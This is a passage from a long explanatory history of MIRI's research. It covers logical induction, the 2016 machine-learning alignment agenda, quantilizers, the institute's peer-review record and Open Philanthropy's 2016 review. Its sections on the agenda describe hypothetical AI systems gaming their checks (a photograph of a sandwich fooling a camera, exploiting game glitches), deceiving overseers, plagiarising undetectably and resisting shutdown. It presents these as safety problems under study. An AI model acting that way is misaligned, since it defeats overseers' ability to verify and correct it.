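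Other theorems connect logical induction to ordinary learning from observation. In the limit, a logical inductor's prices predict a stream of ones and zeros at least as well as Solomonoff's ideal method, apart from a constant factor. If we condition those prices on a new axiom in the usual way, the result is also a logical inductor.

### Probabilities about its own probabilities

A market is a program, so mathematical statements can describe its prices. A logical inductor gives accurate probabilities to such statements. If the price of the nth statement on day n is clearly above $0.70, then on the same day the statement "the price of the nth statement on day n is above $0.70" has a price close to $1.

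Self-reference usually causes paradoxes. Suppose the nth statement is "on day n, the logical inductor's price for this statement is below $0.80". The inductor's price for these statements approaches $0.80 so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on, and in the long run it looks 80% likely to fall just below. Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a friend with a very precise brain scanner who asks you how likely it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will assign this very claim a probability below 80%. Growing confident in the claim gives you a reason to doubt it, and growing doubtful gives you a reason to believe it, so your confidence ends up hovering around 80%.

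A logical inductor also treats its later prices as reliable. Roughly, the probability it gives a statement today, supposing that the statement's price will be above $0.95 next year, is at least about 0.95. It makes an exception for paradoxical statements about those later prices, where relying on them unconditionally would be a mistake. Today's price is also close to the average the inductor expects for the later price, so it never predicts a rise or a fall.

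The proof-based agents that faced the Löbian obstacle lacked this kind of trust, but the theorem covers only part of the problem of Vingean reflection. It applies to a single market that keeps running with more time and more proofs, but an agent that builds a successor has to judge a different design, and its future actions as well as its future beliefs.

### What logical induction leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It has to simulate a growing number of traders and search for prices that suit all of them at once. Allowing only even faster traders, such as those that take at most about n² steps, would reduce the market's running time, but its prices would miss more patterns.

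The guarantees of logical induction also hold only in the limit. One theorem shows that if every price in a logical inductor is changed to zero on day 23, including the price of 1 + 1 = 2, the result is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from one bad day. The criterion therefore places no restriction on the prices of any particular day, even though anyone using them would rely on a particular day's prices. The algorithm itself would not make such an error, but the researchers had only poor bounds on how long its prices take to become reliable.

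Mercier and colleagues, who do not discuss MIRI's work, explained why this sort of guarantee is unsatisfying. Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they usually know how quickly the error shrinks as a sample grows. Mercier and colleagues argued that without that knowledge, a probability that people can calculate only in the limit is as useless to them as one they can't calculate at all. They were writing about fully coherent probabilities, which a logical inductor gives only in the limit. Its prices for the nth statement do improve by day n, but that improvement also comes without a useful rate.

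The researchers could not achieve some of the 17 features. One was that a reasoner who sees more and more examples of a universal law, and no exceptions, should approach certainty that the law holds. No computable method can have this feature and also become coherent in the limit, so they had to give up one or the other.

Logical induction is also not a theory of action. A person making a decision needs to know about a few relevant statements soon, and has to choose which ones are worth thinking about. The algorithm does not make that choice. It was also unclear how well it handles questions about impossible situations. A mathematician can give a sensible answer about how related mathematics would change if Fermat's last theorem were false, although in strict logic anything would follow. An agent that asks what would happen if its own program produced a different output needs the same kind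 of answer, so logical induction did not supply the theory of logical counterfactuals that functional decision theory lacked.

### Later work

In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues again claimed only that the criterion describes part of good reasoning about logic. Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) applied a similar betting approach to predicting observations when the available theories describe only part of the world.

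Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer considered how a bounded reasoner should act in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a sequence of decisions, for which competing, efficiently computable hypotheses recommend actions and predict rewards. The agent must keep testing each hypothesis indefinitely and follow those that deliver the rewards they predict. It learns to value a bet on a distant digit of π at the average payout, much as a logical inductor does. The theory also applies to games against other agents. Like logical induction, it describes long-run behaviour.

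Researchers outside MIRI have also used the market to think about statements that no observation or proof can settle. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* starts from it and calls it the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work in the field, introduces logical induction after discussing programs such as FairBot. Those programs either find the proof they need within their time limit or do not, and logical induction is one answer to what they should believe in the meantime. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (November 2026), on the ideal predictor that MIRI's researchers had started from, cites both logical induction and Kosoy's paper.

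## What did the second agenda, on machine learning, propose?

While Garrabrant's group worked on logical induction, other MIRI researchers turned to machine learning, the approach behind most recent progress in AI. Jessica Taylor led the new work. In a May 2016 blog post, MIRI (2016) announced that she, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half the research team, would spend most of their time on it for at least a year. In July the three and Yudkowsky released the machine-learning agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". MIRI planned to give about half of its research time to the machine-learning agenda and the other half to agent foundations.

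### Why MIRI split its effort

The agent foundations agenda made no assumption about when human-level AI would arrive or how it would work. Deep learning's later success suggested that fairly simple methods could be powerful and general, so Taylor asked what would happen if such methods produced human-level AI. In its August plans, MIRI also said it wanted the machine-learning agenda to draw more of that field's researchers into alignment. It considered this "an important time to nurture" the field's new interest in the problem (MIRI 2016). Taylor expected these researchers to see how the agenda related to their own work more easily than they could with logical uncertainty.

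MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) is the text of a talk in which Taylor assumed that future AI systems would rely heavily on something like deep learning, that human-level AI would arrive within a couple of decades or so, and that it would be a good idea to build AI systems that carry out particular tasks. She was not confident that all of these assumptions were true, but thought they deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

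A task might be building a million houses or curing cancer. People would clarify the task and check the system's plans, but the system would do most of the thinking. Taylor contrasted this with a system told to learn human values and do whatever people would approve of after enough reflection. She hoped the more modest kind would be enough to prevent a global catastrophe, so that people could work on the ambitious kind under less time pressure.

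*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) took two obstacles from Stuart Russell. Designers may give a system an objective that differs from what people want, and a capable system has reason to protect itself and gather resources to achieve whatever objective it has. Researchers can therefore try to specify better objectives, or to build systems that avoid serious harm even when the objective is wrong. MIRI had made the least progress on these two parts of its 2014 agenda.

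Greater ability can make the first obstacle worse. A program that learns to play a video game from its score may find a glitch that gives points and stop playing properly, and a more capable program finds more of these glitches.

Taylor and colleagues wanted methods that would still work on much more capable systems, so they rejected any that relied on a system failing to detect something. They also rejected methods that work in theory but require too much computation to run, a constraint that much of the agent foundations agenda deliberately ignored.

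### Keeping people involved

Three of the eight problems concern systems that depend on human judgement. One of these, ambiguity identification, carries over from the 2014 agenda. The problem is to build a system that asks a person when its training examples do not determine how to classify a new case, such as a tank in sunshine when every tank in the examples was under cloud.

An existing method called "Knows What It Knows" learning does this in simple cases. The learner keeps a list of hypotheses that fit the data so far. It answers when their predictions roughly agree and otherwise asks a person. Suppose there are 100 hypotheses that each give a definite yes or no, and one of them is right. Every reply rules out at least one hypothesis, so the learner asks at most 99 questions and never gives a wrong answer. But in 2016 efficient versions existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, and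 in the real world all the hypotheses may be wrong.

Taylor tried a weaker assumption, which she called a grain of truth:

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

Here f is any way of labelling all the cases, Q(f) is the probability the system gives it, and P(f) is the probability the system should give it. With k = 10, a labelling with a P(f) of 30% must have a Q(f) of at least 3%. Her early results suggested that a system that meets this condition could perform fairly well and avoid catastrophic mistakes in at least some settings.

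Robust human imitation is the problem of training a system to do what a trusted person would do after some thought. One approach trains two programs against each other. The imitator writes answers, and the judge learns to distinguish them from a person's. If the judge can detect errors in grammar but not in content, the imitator learns only to write grammatical answers. Taylor and colleagues also thought that imitating an expert might be harder than doing the expert's job, because a system that copies an engineer may need a detailed model of the engineer's mind.

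Informed oversight deals with work that is hard to check. A system that writes novels could plagiarise an existing novel by rewording it, and even a reader much cleverer than the system might not notice, because copying is easier than detecting a copy. Christiano had suggested training the system to produce a report with each novel, such as a list of the books it drew on, and to make the report informative even when that lowers the novel's score. Nobody knew what the report should contain if the system might cheat in a way its overseers had not imagined.

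### Better goals and fewer side effects

Taylor and colleagues illustrated environmental goals with the task of getting a sandwich into a room. A camera, a set of scales and a person with a button can all indicate whether the sandwich is there. But a system that learns only to satisfy these checks could put a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock on the scales, and trick the person into pressing the button.

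They sketched a way to distinguish a real sandwich from the fake. Someone puts a real sandwich in the room, and the system records the state of its world-model at that moment. It then learns to summarise every state as a few numbers, chosen to predict what it would observe after various actions. A state scores well if its numbers are close to those of the recorded state. The fake scores badly because its numbers differ, since moving the camera would reveal the paper.

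A cleverer system could connect itself to a simulated room containing a sandwich. Whatever it did next, it would observe the same things as in a real room with a sandwich, so the two states could have the same numbers. But just before entering the simulation, it could still have looked around and found no sandwich, so its numbers would have been far from the goal. If the numbers can change only slowly, they must still be far from the goal just after it enters. Taylor and colleagues had not made this idea precise or tested it, and it does not obviously prevent a gradual drift towards the goal.

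Conservative concepts are meant to exclude strange solutions. A system that has learned about burritos from 100 examples might make tiny ones, which are cheap and still count as burritos. A good concept would rule these out without being so narrow that only exact copies of the examples qualify. MIRI compared this with ambiguity identification using the example of a cooking robot that finds little in the fridge and has to decide whether to cook the cat. A robot that identifies ambiguities would ask whether cats are food, while a conservative robot would assume they are not.

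Impact measures are meant to limit side effects that nobody thought to forbid. For example, a system building a house for a homeless family should not take materials from the neighbours' houses. Armstrong and Ben Levinstein had proposed penalising the difference between the world the system expects to produce and the world as it would be if the system did nothing. But the family moving in is also a difference, so the system could reduce its penalty by building the house and keeping the family out. Taylor and colleagues suggested exempting whatever follows from achieving the goal, but that would also exempt some bad results, such as a badly designed house falling down.

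Averting instrumental incentives extends the shutdown problem to other actions that help with almost any goal, such as acquiring money. Taylor and colleagues hoped to find one method that would remove many such incentives, including unforeseen ones. They considered a system designed to treat itself as flawed and therefore defer to people who try to switch it off, but they recognized that its model of its own flaws might also be wrong.

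### Mild optimisation and quantilizers

The remaining problem, mild optimisation, is to build a system that achieves its goal well enough without trying as hard as it can. A maximiser told to make 1,000 paperclips may use every available resource to become slightly more certain that it has made them. A simple remedy is to have the system accept any plan with, say, a 99.9% chance of success, but the first such plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible.

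Taylor had already proposed a more exact answer, the quantilizer, in a paper that MIRI announced in November 2015. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. If q is 1, it follows the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions with nonzero probability in the base distribution.

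Suppose each action a has probability D(a) in the base distribution and does some harm h(a), which is never negative and which the utility function may ignore. A quantilizer takes the action with probability at most D(a)/q, so

expected harm ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × (expected harm of the base distribution)

With 1,000 equally likely actions and q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the top ten, so each of these has a probability of 1/10 instead of 1/1,000. If one of the 1,000 actions does $500,000 of damage and the rest do none, the expected damage under the base distribution is $500. The quantilizer's expected damage is $50,000, or 100 times as much, if the damaging action is in the top ten, and zero if it isn't. A maximiser does the full $500,000 of damage if that action ranks first.

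The difference grows with the number of actions. With a million actions, the expected damage is 50 cents under the base distribution and at most $50 with the quantilizer, but a maximiser could still do $500,000 of damage. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee about harm achieves a higher expected utility.

The guarantee gives little protection if the base distribution is unsafe. If ten of the 1,000 actions are disastrous, a random choice leads to disaster 1% of the time. If those ten also rank highest, the quantilizer is certain to choose one. But a very safe base distribution may be useless for hard tasks, since even the top 1% of ordinary human actions are unlikely to cure cancer.

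Taylor found that quantilizers also do badly when they make repeated choices. Suppose a disaster requires two particular actions in a row, each with a probability of 1/1,000. The base distribution produces it once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that ranks both actions in its top ten produces it once in 100, or 10,000 times as often. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* later extended the method to sequences of decisions and gave a polynomial-time algorithm.

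Ryan Carey, who had worked on the agenda at MIRI, tested quantilizers on three simple games in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019). Carey gave each learner human demonstrations and a deliberately imperfect score. In one game, the score rewarded a hopping figure for leaning forward, and an ordinary learner made the figure lean until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the ordinary learners in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey noted that a real quantilizer has to estimate the base distribution from a limited number of examples, which adds errors that the theorem doesn't account for.

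### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016, a month before MIRI released its agenda, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The two groups had been talking to each other. Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, had suggested many of the initial ideas for MIRI's agenda, and Amodei, Olah and Jacob Steinhardt had discussed it with MIRI. Four of the eight problems have a rough counterpart in the other paper:

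| MIRI's machine-learning agenda | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity identification | Robustness to distributional change |
| Informed oversight | Scalable oversight |
| Environmental goals | Avoiding reward hacking |
| Impact measures | Avoiding negative side effects |
| Human imitation, conservative concepts, mild optimisation, averting instrumental incentives | No direct counterpart |
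| No direct counterpart | Safe exploration |

Even the matching problems differ in emphasis. Amodei and his co-authors studied oversight mainly because human feedback is expensive. Taylor and colleagues were more concerned that a system might deceive its overseers, which could happen even if feedback cost nothing.

*Concrete Problems* concentrated on questions that researchers could test on the systems of the time. One was safe exploration, the question of how a program can learn by trial and error without doing damage, which already mattered for robots. Taylor and colleagues focused more on questions with little existing research. This made their agenda harder for machine-learning researchers to take up, although it was partly meant to attract them.

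According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), the publication of *Concrete Problems* led the institute to spend less time on outreach to AI researchers in general and more on collaboration with people it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. Open Philanthropy had also said it was interested in funding the kind of research the paper described. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposed that systems learn their objectives from users' feedback, cited both agendas among the many works it built on.

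### What came of the agenda

MIRI held three workshops on the agenda in 2016. Taylor and Carey posted results on learners that detect their own biases, and Carey set up software for a machine-learning project with LaVictoire. MIRI had predicted modest progress that year, or 3 on its five-point scale, on both error tolerance and value specification. It scored actual progress at 1 on error tolerance and 2 on value specification. MIRI attributed the shortfall partly to how new the work was and partly to the time its researchers had spent writing up results and proposals.

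By April 2017 Taylor was working with Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat on a different question, whether an ideal predictor such as Solomonoff's could give rise to agents with goals of their own. MIRI predicted a score of only 1 for both areas that year. Within about 18 months of announcing the agenda, MIRI had lost all three people assigned to it.

MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reported that the institute had reduced its focus on the agenda because the problems seemed "less obviously tractable" than its other research, and that the researchers had left for other projects on good terms. The departures left few people to do the work, but they were probably not the only cause of the reduced focus, since Taylor had changed subject before she left. An outside reviewer who had thought the turn to machine learning was a mistake judged in *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018) that it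 was smaller in practice than MIRI had announced, since most of MIRI's published work was still on agent foundations.

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still study several of the eight problems, often under the names used in *Concrete Problems*. They usually treat informed oversight as part of scalable oversight, and use "reward hacking" for cases where a system gets the right sensor readings or a high score without doing the task. Out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising unfamiliar inputs, covers much of ambiguity identification. Thornley's agents with incomplete preferences are a recent attempt to remove one instrumental incentive, to avoid shutdown.

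Quantilizers have remained mostly theoretical. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a supporter of "risk-averse AIs" described how to train a quantilizer as an open problem. Risk-averse AIs would still maximise expected utility, but each further gain would be worth less to them than the one before, making gambles for very large gains less attractive.

A common way of using language models has a similar guarantee. The model generates N answers, and a second program picks the one it scores highest. No answer is more than N times as likely as it was under the model alone, so the expected harm is at most N times the model's own. The model is the base distribution here, so the limit means little unless the model's ordinary answers are safe.

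## What did MIRI publish, and how much of it passed peer review?

MIRI lists 39 technical papers for 2014 to 2017. Nine had appeared at a peer-reviewed conference by the end of 2017, and four more appeared at a conference or in a journal later. MIRI published logical induction as a preprint, which authors post online themselves, and the machine-learning agenda as a technical report, which an institute issues under its own name. Neither kind of paper has to pass peer review, in which independent specialists advise a journal or conference whether to accept a paper. MIRI published quantilizers as a workshop paper.

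### What the venues mean

Computer science conferences usually review complete papers and publish the ones they accept, and a paper at a leading conference can count for as much as a journal article. In most other sciences, journals matter more than conferences.

The best-known AI conference that accepted MIRI's work was UAI, the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Rob Bensinger, answering questions online for MIRI (2016), called it a top-ten AI conference. Three others were smaller and more specialised. ITP (Interactive Theorem Proving) is for people who build and use proof assistants. LORI (Logic, Rationality and Interaction) and TARK (Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge) bring together logicians, philosophers, economists and computer scientists who study reasoning. Specialists have approved any paper accepted at these three, but few machine-learning researchers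 will see it.

The AGI conference covers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It peer-reviews its papers, and Springer publishes them. But the conference is somewhat separate from mainstream AI research, and its attendees already take general AI seriously, so an acceptance there is weaker evidence of what the wider field thinks.

MIRI's researchers presented papers at workshops attached to AAAI and IJCAI, two of the main general conferences in AI, but not in their main programmes. Workshops have their own organisers, who usually review more lightly and welcome unfinished work.

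### The record

MIRI lists 50 publications under the years 2014 to 2017, and this section uses MIRI's years. The count of 39 leaves out eight on strategy, forecasting, ethics and other non-technical subjects, two guides for newcomers, and the abridged "Logical Induction", which is counted with the full paper. Each paper is counted once, under the most formal kind of outlet that published any version of it, even if that version was shorter or came out after 2017.

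| Paper | Year | Where it appeared | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence | 2014 | AGI 2014 | Conference |
| Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem | 2014 | AAAI 2014 workshop | Workshop |
| Corrigibility | 2014 | AAAI 2015 workshop | Workshop |
| Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests | 2014 | *The Technological Singularity* (2017) | Book chapter |
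| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 2015 | ITP 2015 | Conference |
| Reflective Oracles | 2015 | LORI 2015, abridged | Conference |
| Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI | 2015 | AGI 2015 | Conference |
| Toward Idealized Decision Theory | 2015 | AGI 2015, abridged | Conference |
| Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test | 2015 | AGI 2016 | Conference |
| Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI | 2015 | AAAI 2015 workshop | Workshop |
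| The Value Learning Problem | 2015 | IJCAI 2016 workshop; *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018) | Book chapter |
| A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem | 2016 | UAI 2016 | Conference |
| Safely Interruptible Agents | 2016 | UAI 2016 | Conference |
| Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents | 2016 | *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* (2019) | Journal |
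| Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators | 2016 | *Journal of Applied Logics* (listed as forthcoming, 2020) | Journal |
| Quantilizers | 2016 | AAAI 2016 workshop | Workshop |
| Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals | 2016 | AAAI 2016 workshop | Workshop |
| Defining Human Values for Value Learners | 2016 | AAAI 2016 workshop | Workshop |
| A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience | 2017 | TARK 2017 | Conference |
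| Cheating Death in Damascus | 2017 | Formal Epistemology Workshop 2017; *The Journal of Philosophy* (2020) | Journal |
| Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework | 2017 | AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (2018) | Conference |

MIRI lists the other 18 only as technical reports, working papers, notes or preprints:

| Year | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma; UDT with Known Search Order; Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics; Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic; "Loudness"; Tiling Agents in Causal Graphs; Botworld 1.1; Distributions Allowing Tiling of Staged Subjective EU Maximizers |
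| 2015 | Vingean Reflection; Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models; Questions of Reasoning under Logical Uncertainty |
| 2016 | Logical Induction; Inductive Coherence; Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays; Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems |
| 2017 | Functional Decision Theory; Forecasting Using Incomplete Models; Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning |

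The totals depend on the date, because some papers moved up a class after 2017:

| Class | By the end of 2017 | Including later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Conference or journal | 9 | 13 |
| Workshop | 8 | 6 |
| Book chapter | 1 | 2 |
| Technical report or preprint only | 21 | 18 |

The papers at the centre of the programme passed peer review less often than average. Of the six that supported the 2014 agenda, only the one on decision theory appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, in shortened form. None of the 39 papers appeared at NeurIPS or ICML, the leading machine-learning conferences. The first NeurIPS paper on MIRI's list, by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, is from 2018.

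In June 2015, Soares predicted that MIRI would publish about as much that year as in 2014, then publish more papers of higher quality from 2016. The two UAI papers of 2016 matched his prediction of higher quality. But the number of conference papers rose from one in 2014 to four in 2015, then fell to three in 2016 and one in 2017, while the research team grew from three people to about nine.

### Rejections and delays

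Soares said in the same discussion that various journals had rejected several of MIRI's papers because of their "weird AI motivation". He expected this to happen less as concern about AI became more respectable. MIRI could also leave the motivation out. As far as Soares remembered, the ITP paper had omitted it entirely.

In 2016, Soares predicted that Open Philanthropy's reviewers would respond to the paper on inductive coherence much as reviewers at IJCAI had responded to papers he did not name. He expected most of them to find the paper well written and correct, but to be unsure whether the mathematics was hard, what problem it was meant to solve or what use it had. The only IJCAI paper MIRI lists for these years is "The Value Learning Problem", which appeared at a workshop, not in the main programme.

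"Logical Induction" has never appeared in full in a journal or at a conference, according to MIRI's list. Only the short account at TARK has passed peer review. MIRI circulated an abridged draft on 6 August 2016 and posted the full paper on 12 September. The authors had revised it three times by December 2017, according to MIRI's revisions page. In the comments on its autumn 2016 fundraising post, MIRI said it was submitting the paper to journals.

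The main paper on functional decision theory also remained a preprint after a journal rejected it. The shorter "Cheating Death in Damascus", which defends the same theory, appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* three years after it appeared at a workshop. Critch's paper on bounded proofs took about as long to reach *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Both journals are among the most respected in their fields, but neither paper was published in time to count in an assessment of MIRI in 2017.

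### The critics' case

Complaints about peer review began before the agenda came out. In October 2014, Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* quoted a critic who had a doctorate in physics and worked in machine learning. The critic found the papers on Löb's theorem interesting but said that none of the results had passed peer review. That was slightly too harsh, because Fallenstein and Soares had presented a reviewed paper on the subject at the AGI conference that August. But MIRI still lists the main paper, on tiling agents by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, as a draft.

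The longest argument took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Under MIRI's 2016 fundraising post, one commenter accepted that the institute might not be aiming for academic publications. But he saw little evidence of good research by other measures either, such as endorsements from academics, collaboration or interest from industry. He did not think that MIRI's assurances could justify a budget of $2 million a year. He found the new UAI papers encouraging, but pointed out that one of them was by Armstrong, whose main support came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. (Armstrong's co-author worked at DeepMind, so MIRI's own staff had helped write only one of the two.)

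The record supports much of this. Nine conference papers is a small number for the about $6.2 million MIRI spent from 2014 to 2017, though much of that money went on workshops, fellowships and running the organisation. The commenter also bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be no more favourable than its first. He lost, and the winner gave the money to MIRI.

Critics also thought MIRI's researchers did not know the neighbouring literature well enough. One Open Philanthropy reviewer said the paper on unbounded delays could have used an existing framework for learning from late feedback instead of introducing its own with unclear definitions. Soares replied that the differences from standard work mattered for MIRI's purposes, but admitted that the notation was stranger than it needed to be, since "we aren't natives to this subfield".

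This was partly why Muehlhauser had wanted more experienced researchers in 2013. By October 2016, MIRI had considered hiring a senior mathematician to supervise its researchers and decided against it. It did not think a lack of supervision was holding the research back, and it had not found that senior people were better at turning vague problems into mathematics.

The commenter under the fundraising post also asked how MIRI expected to get academics to cite its work. Citations can show influence that is not apparent from a list of venues. Thornley's 2024 theorems build on "Corrigibility", a workshop paper, and philosophers have argued at length about the preprint on functional decision theory. These individual cases do not show that MIRI's work had much influence on computer science as a whole, especially since many of the readers were already interested in AI safety or decision theory.

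### MIRI's reply

Soares argued that MIRI's papers fit awkwardly in journals because MIRI deliberately chose problems that academia and industry were unlikely to work on, and approached them from an unusual direction. For example, philosophers of decision theory often ask which choice seems reasonable, whereas MIRI asked how to program a deterministic robot to choose well. He thought MIRI's most interesting results came from easy problems that the standard methods did not suit, and that this was part of the reason for having a nonprofit work on them.

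Specialists in theorem proving, logic, game theory and philosophy accepted MIRI's papers when these contained a self-contained result or argument that they could assess. Many of the papers that stayed outside peer review mainly described an open problem, which is harder to referee than a theorem. That difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, though, because "Logical Induction" contains plenty of theorems.

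MIRI's other argument was about time. In 2015, its three researchers were also running workshops, assessing recruits and attending conferences, and Soares called writing "a huge bottleneck". A year later, he thought they had spent too much time on writing and could have written less, and faster, for both "Logical Induction" and the machine-learning agenda. Bensinger added that MIRI's independence let it work on problems that academic careers do not reward, and that it might as well be at a university if it adopted the universities' pressure to publish.

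Writing less would also have had a drawback, because some leading researchers already found MIRI's work too much effort to follow, and a paper that satisfies referees is usually easier for other outsiders to use.

MIRI treated publication as one measure of success. In June 2015, Soares was tracking the number of papers in conferences and journals, and the number in prestigious ones. He also considered progress on the core problems important, but said it was so hard to measure that MIRI needed more concrete figures as well. When someone asked in October 2016 how a person without advanced mathematics could judge the work, Bensinger suggested gathering many indirect signs, including the UAI presentation.

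In the same session, someone answering for MIRI forecast what machine-learning researchers who found AIXI useful would think of "Logical Induction" after spending a couple of hours on it. They gave a 70% chance that at least 40% of these researchers would think it at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI. Checking this would require a survey, whereas a paper's place of publication is easy to look up.

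MIRI also often asked outsiders to check proofs and citations before it released a paper. Even so, one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers found gaps in the main proof of the paper on unbounded delays, and Taylor then posted clarifications. Formal peer review also missed a gap in the paper on the grain of truth problem, which UAI accepted in 2016. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues pointed out and filled that gap nine years later.

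## How did Open Philanthropy judge the work?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered a large grant to MIRI. Its staff found MIRI's work unusually hard to judge, because it often didn't fit into any academic field and few outsiders had the background to assess it. They therefore commissioned reviews from computer scientists and published many of them along with their own reasoning. Nick Beckstead led the investigation. The published judgements were mainly his, Karnofsky's and those of Daniel Dewey, who ran the programme on risks from advanced AI.

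### How the review worked

MIRI submitted five pieces of work from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy:

- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on a proof system that can trust a copy of itself
- "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Kosoy on estimating answers that take too long to calculate
- "Inductive Coherence", on probabilities that respect logical relations
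- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", on learning from results that arrive late
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

All five papers were on highly reliable agent design, and all but the HOL paper were about logical uncertainty. The review therefore did not cover MIRI's work on corrigibility, value learning or decision theory. It also left out the machine-learning agenda, on which MIRI had done very little by then.

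Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano might have worked on, since he was one of its advisers. Soares had drawn up a slightly different list. He counted "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" as one result, and his fifth was the paper on the grain of truth problem. He thought that paper had at least a 40% chance of a good review from an outsider, higher than any of the others, but Open Philanthropy did not include it. (The paper relied on reflective oracles, which Christiano had helped to develop, so the concern about conflicts of interest may explain the omission.)

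The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Two of them reviewed each of the papers on logical uncertainty, but only one reviewed the HOL paper, because Open Philanthropy had trouble finding anyone with the right background. Two of four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei) also reviewed each written paper. Logical induction, which MIRI considered its most impressive result, had no outside review because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Dewey reviewed it, after a presentation in person.

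Beckstead wanted the outsiders to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether the results improved understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. The outsiders did not have to say whether the work would make AI safer. The advisers judged that, along with how far each paper advanced MIRI's own agenda.

Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and often talked with MIRI's staff. At the end, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to discuss their impressions. Open Philanthropy later published nine anonymous reviews, five by outsiders and four by advisers.

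### The reviews, paper by paper

The HOL paper did best. Its outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's collection estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. It required both advanced logic and skill in building software, a rare combination. Such a person could probably finish the programming in well under a year, but the reviewer thought that planning it had taken real conceptual leaps. Logicians already knew that a system needs some kind of layering to check its own proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar's new steps were to connect this idea with self-updating software and build the layers in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer found the paper "exceptionally well-written" and recommended supporting a follow-on project.

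The advisers were less enthusiastic about the paper's value for safety. One called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it less promising than typical safety research. The other called it fairly typical. This adviser found its assumptions about future AI somewhat less plausible than those behind some other safety work, but thought the case for its relevance was significantly stronger if the assumptions held.

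"Inductive Coherence" received less favorable reviews. The two outside reviewers found no errors but saw little use for the result. The first asked why Garrabrant and colleagues had chosen these conditions for good reasoning, and saw no reason for people making real decisions to satisfy them. The algorithm's running time also grows doubly exponentially, roughly as 2^(2^n). At n = 5 that is about 4 billion steps, and at n = 6 about 18 billion billion. Anyone who needed an answer soon would have to use an early estimate, and the reviewer suspected that no program could determine how close such an estimate was to the final value.

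Soares replied that no computer could run the existing ideal methods, so even a doubly exponential algorithm was progress. He agreed with the second reviewer that the paper lacked a natural example in which the new method succeeded and older ones failed, and he supplied one. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms. Demski's earlier method treats them as independent, like coin tosses, so the probability that they are all true is zero. A reasoner using that method therefore cannot start by assuming that ordinary arithmetic is correct.

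The first reviewer had also glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and thought their authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer said to take this opinion with "a huge grain of salt" and was enthusiastic about the general area.

An adviser thought "Inductive Coherence" was better written than most conference papers, but expected stronger results from studying a real system, such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. If AlphaGo rates a position as winning, it should also rate as winning any position from which it can reach that one in a single move. This resembles the logical relations in MIRI's paper, and the adviser expected it would be easy to show that more search and training make these ratings more consistent.

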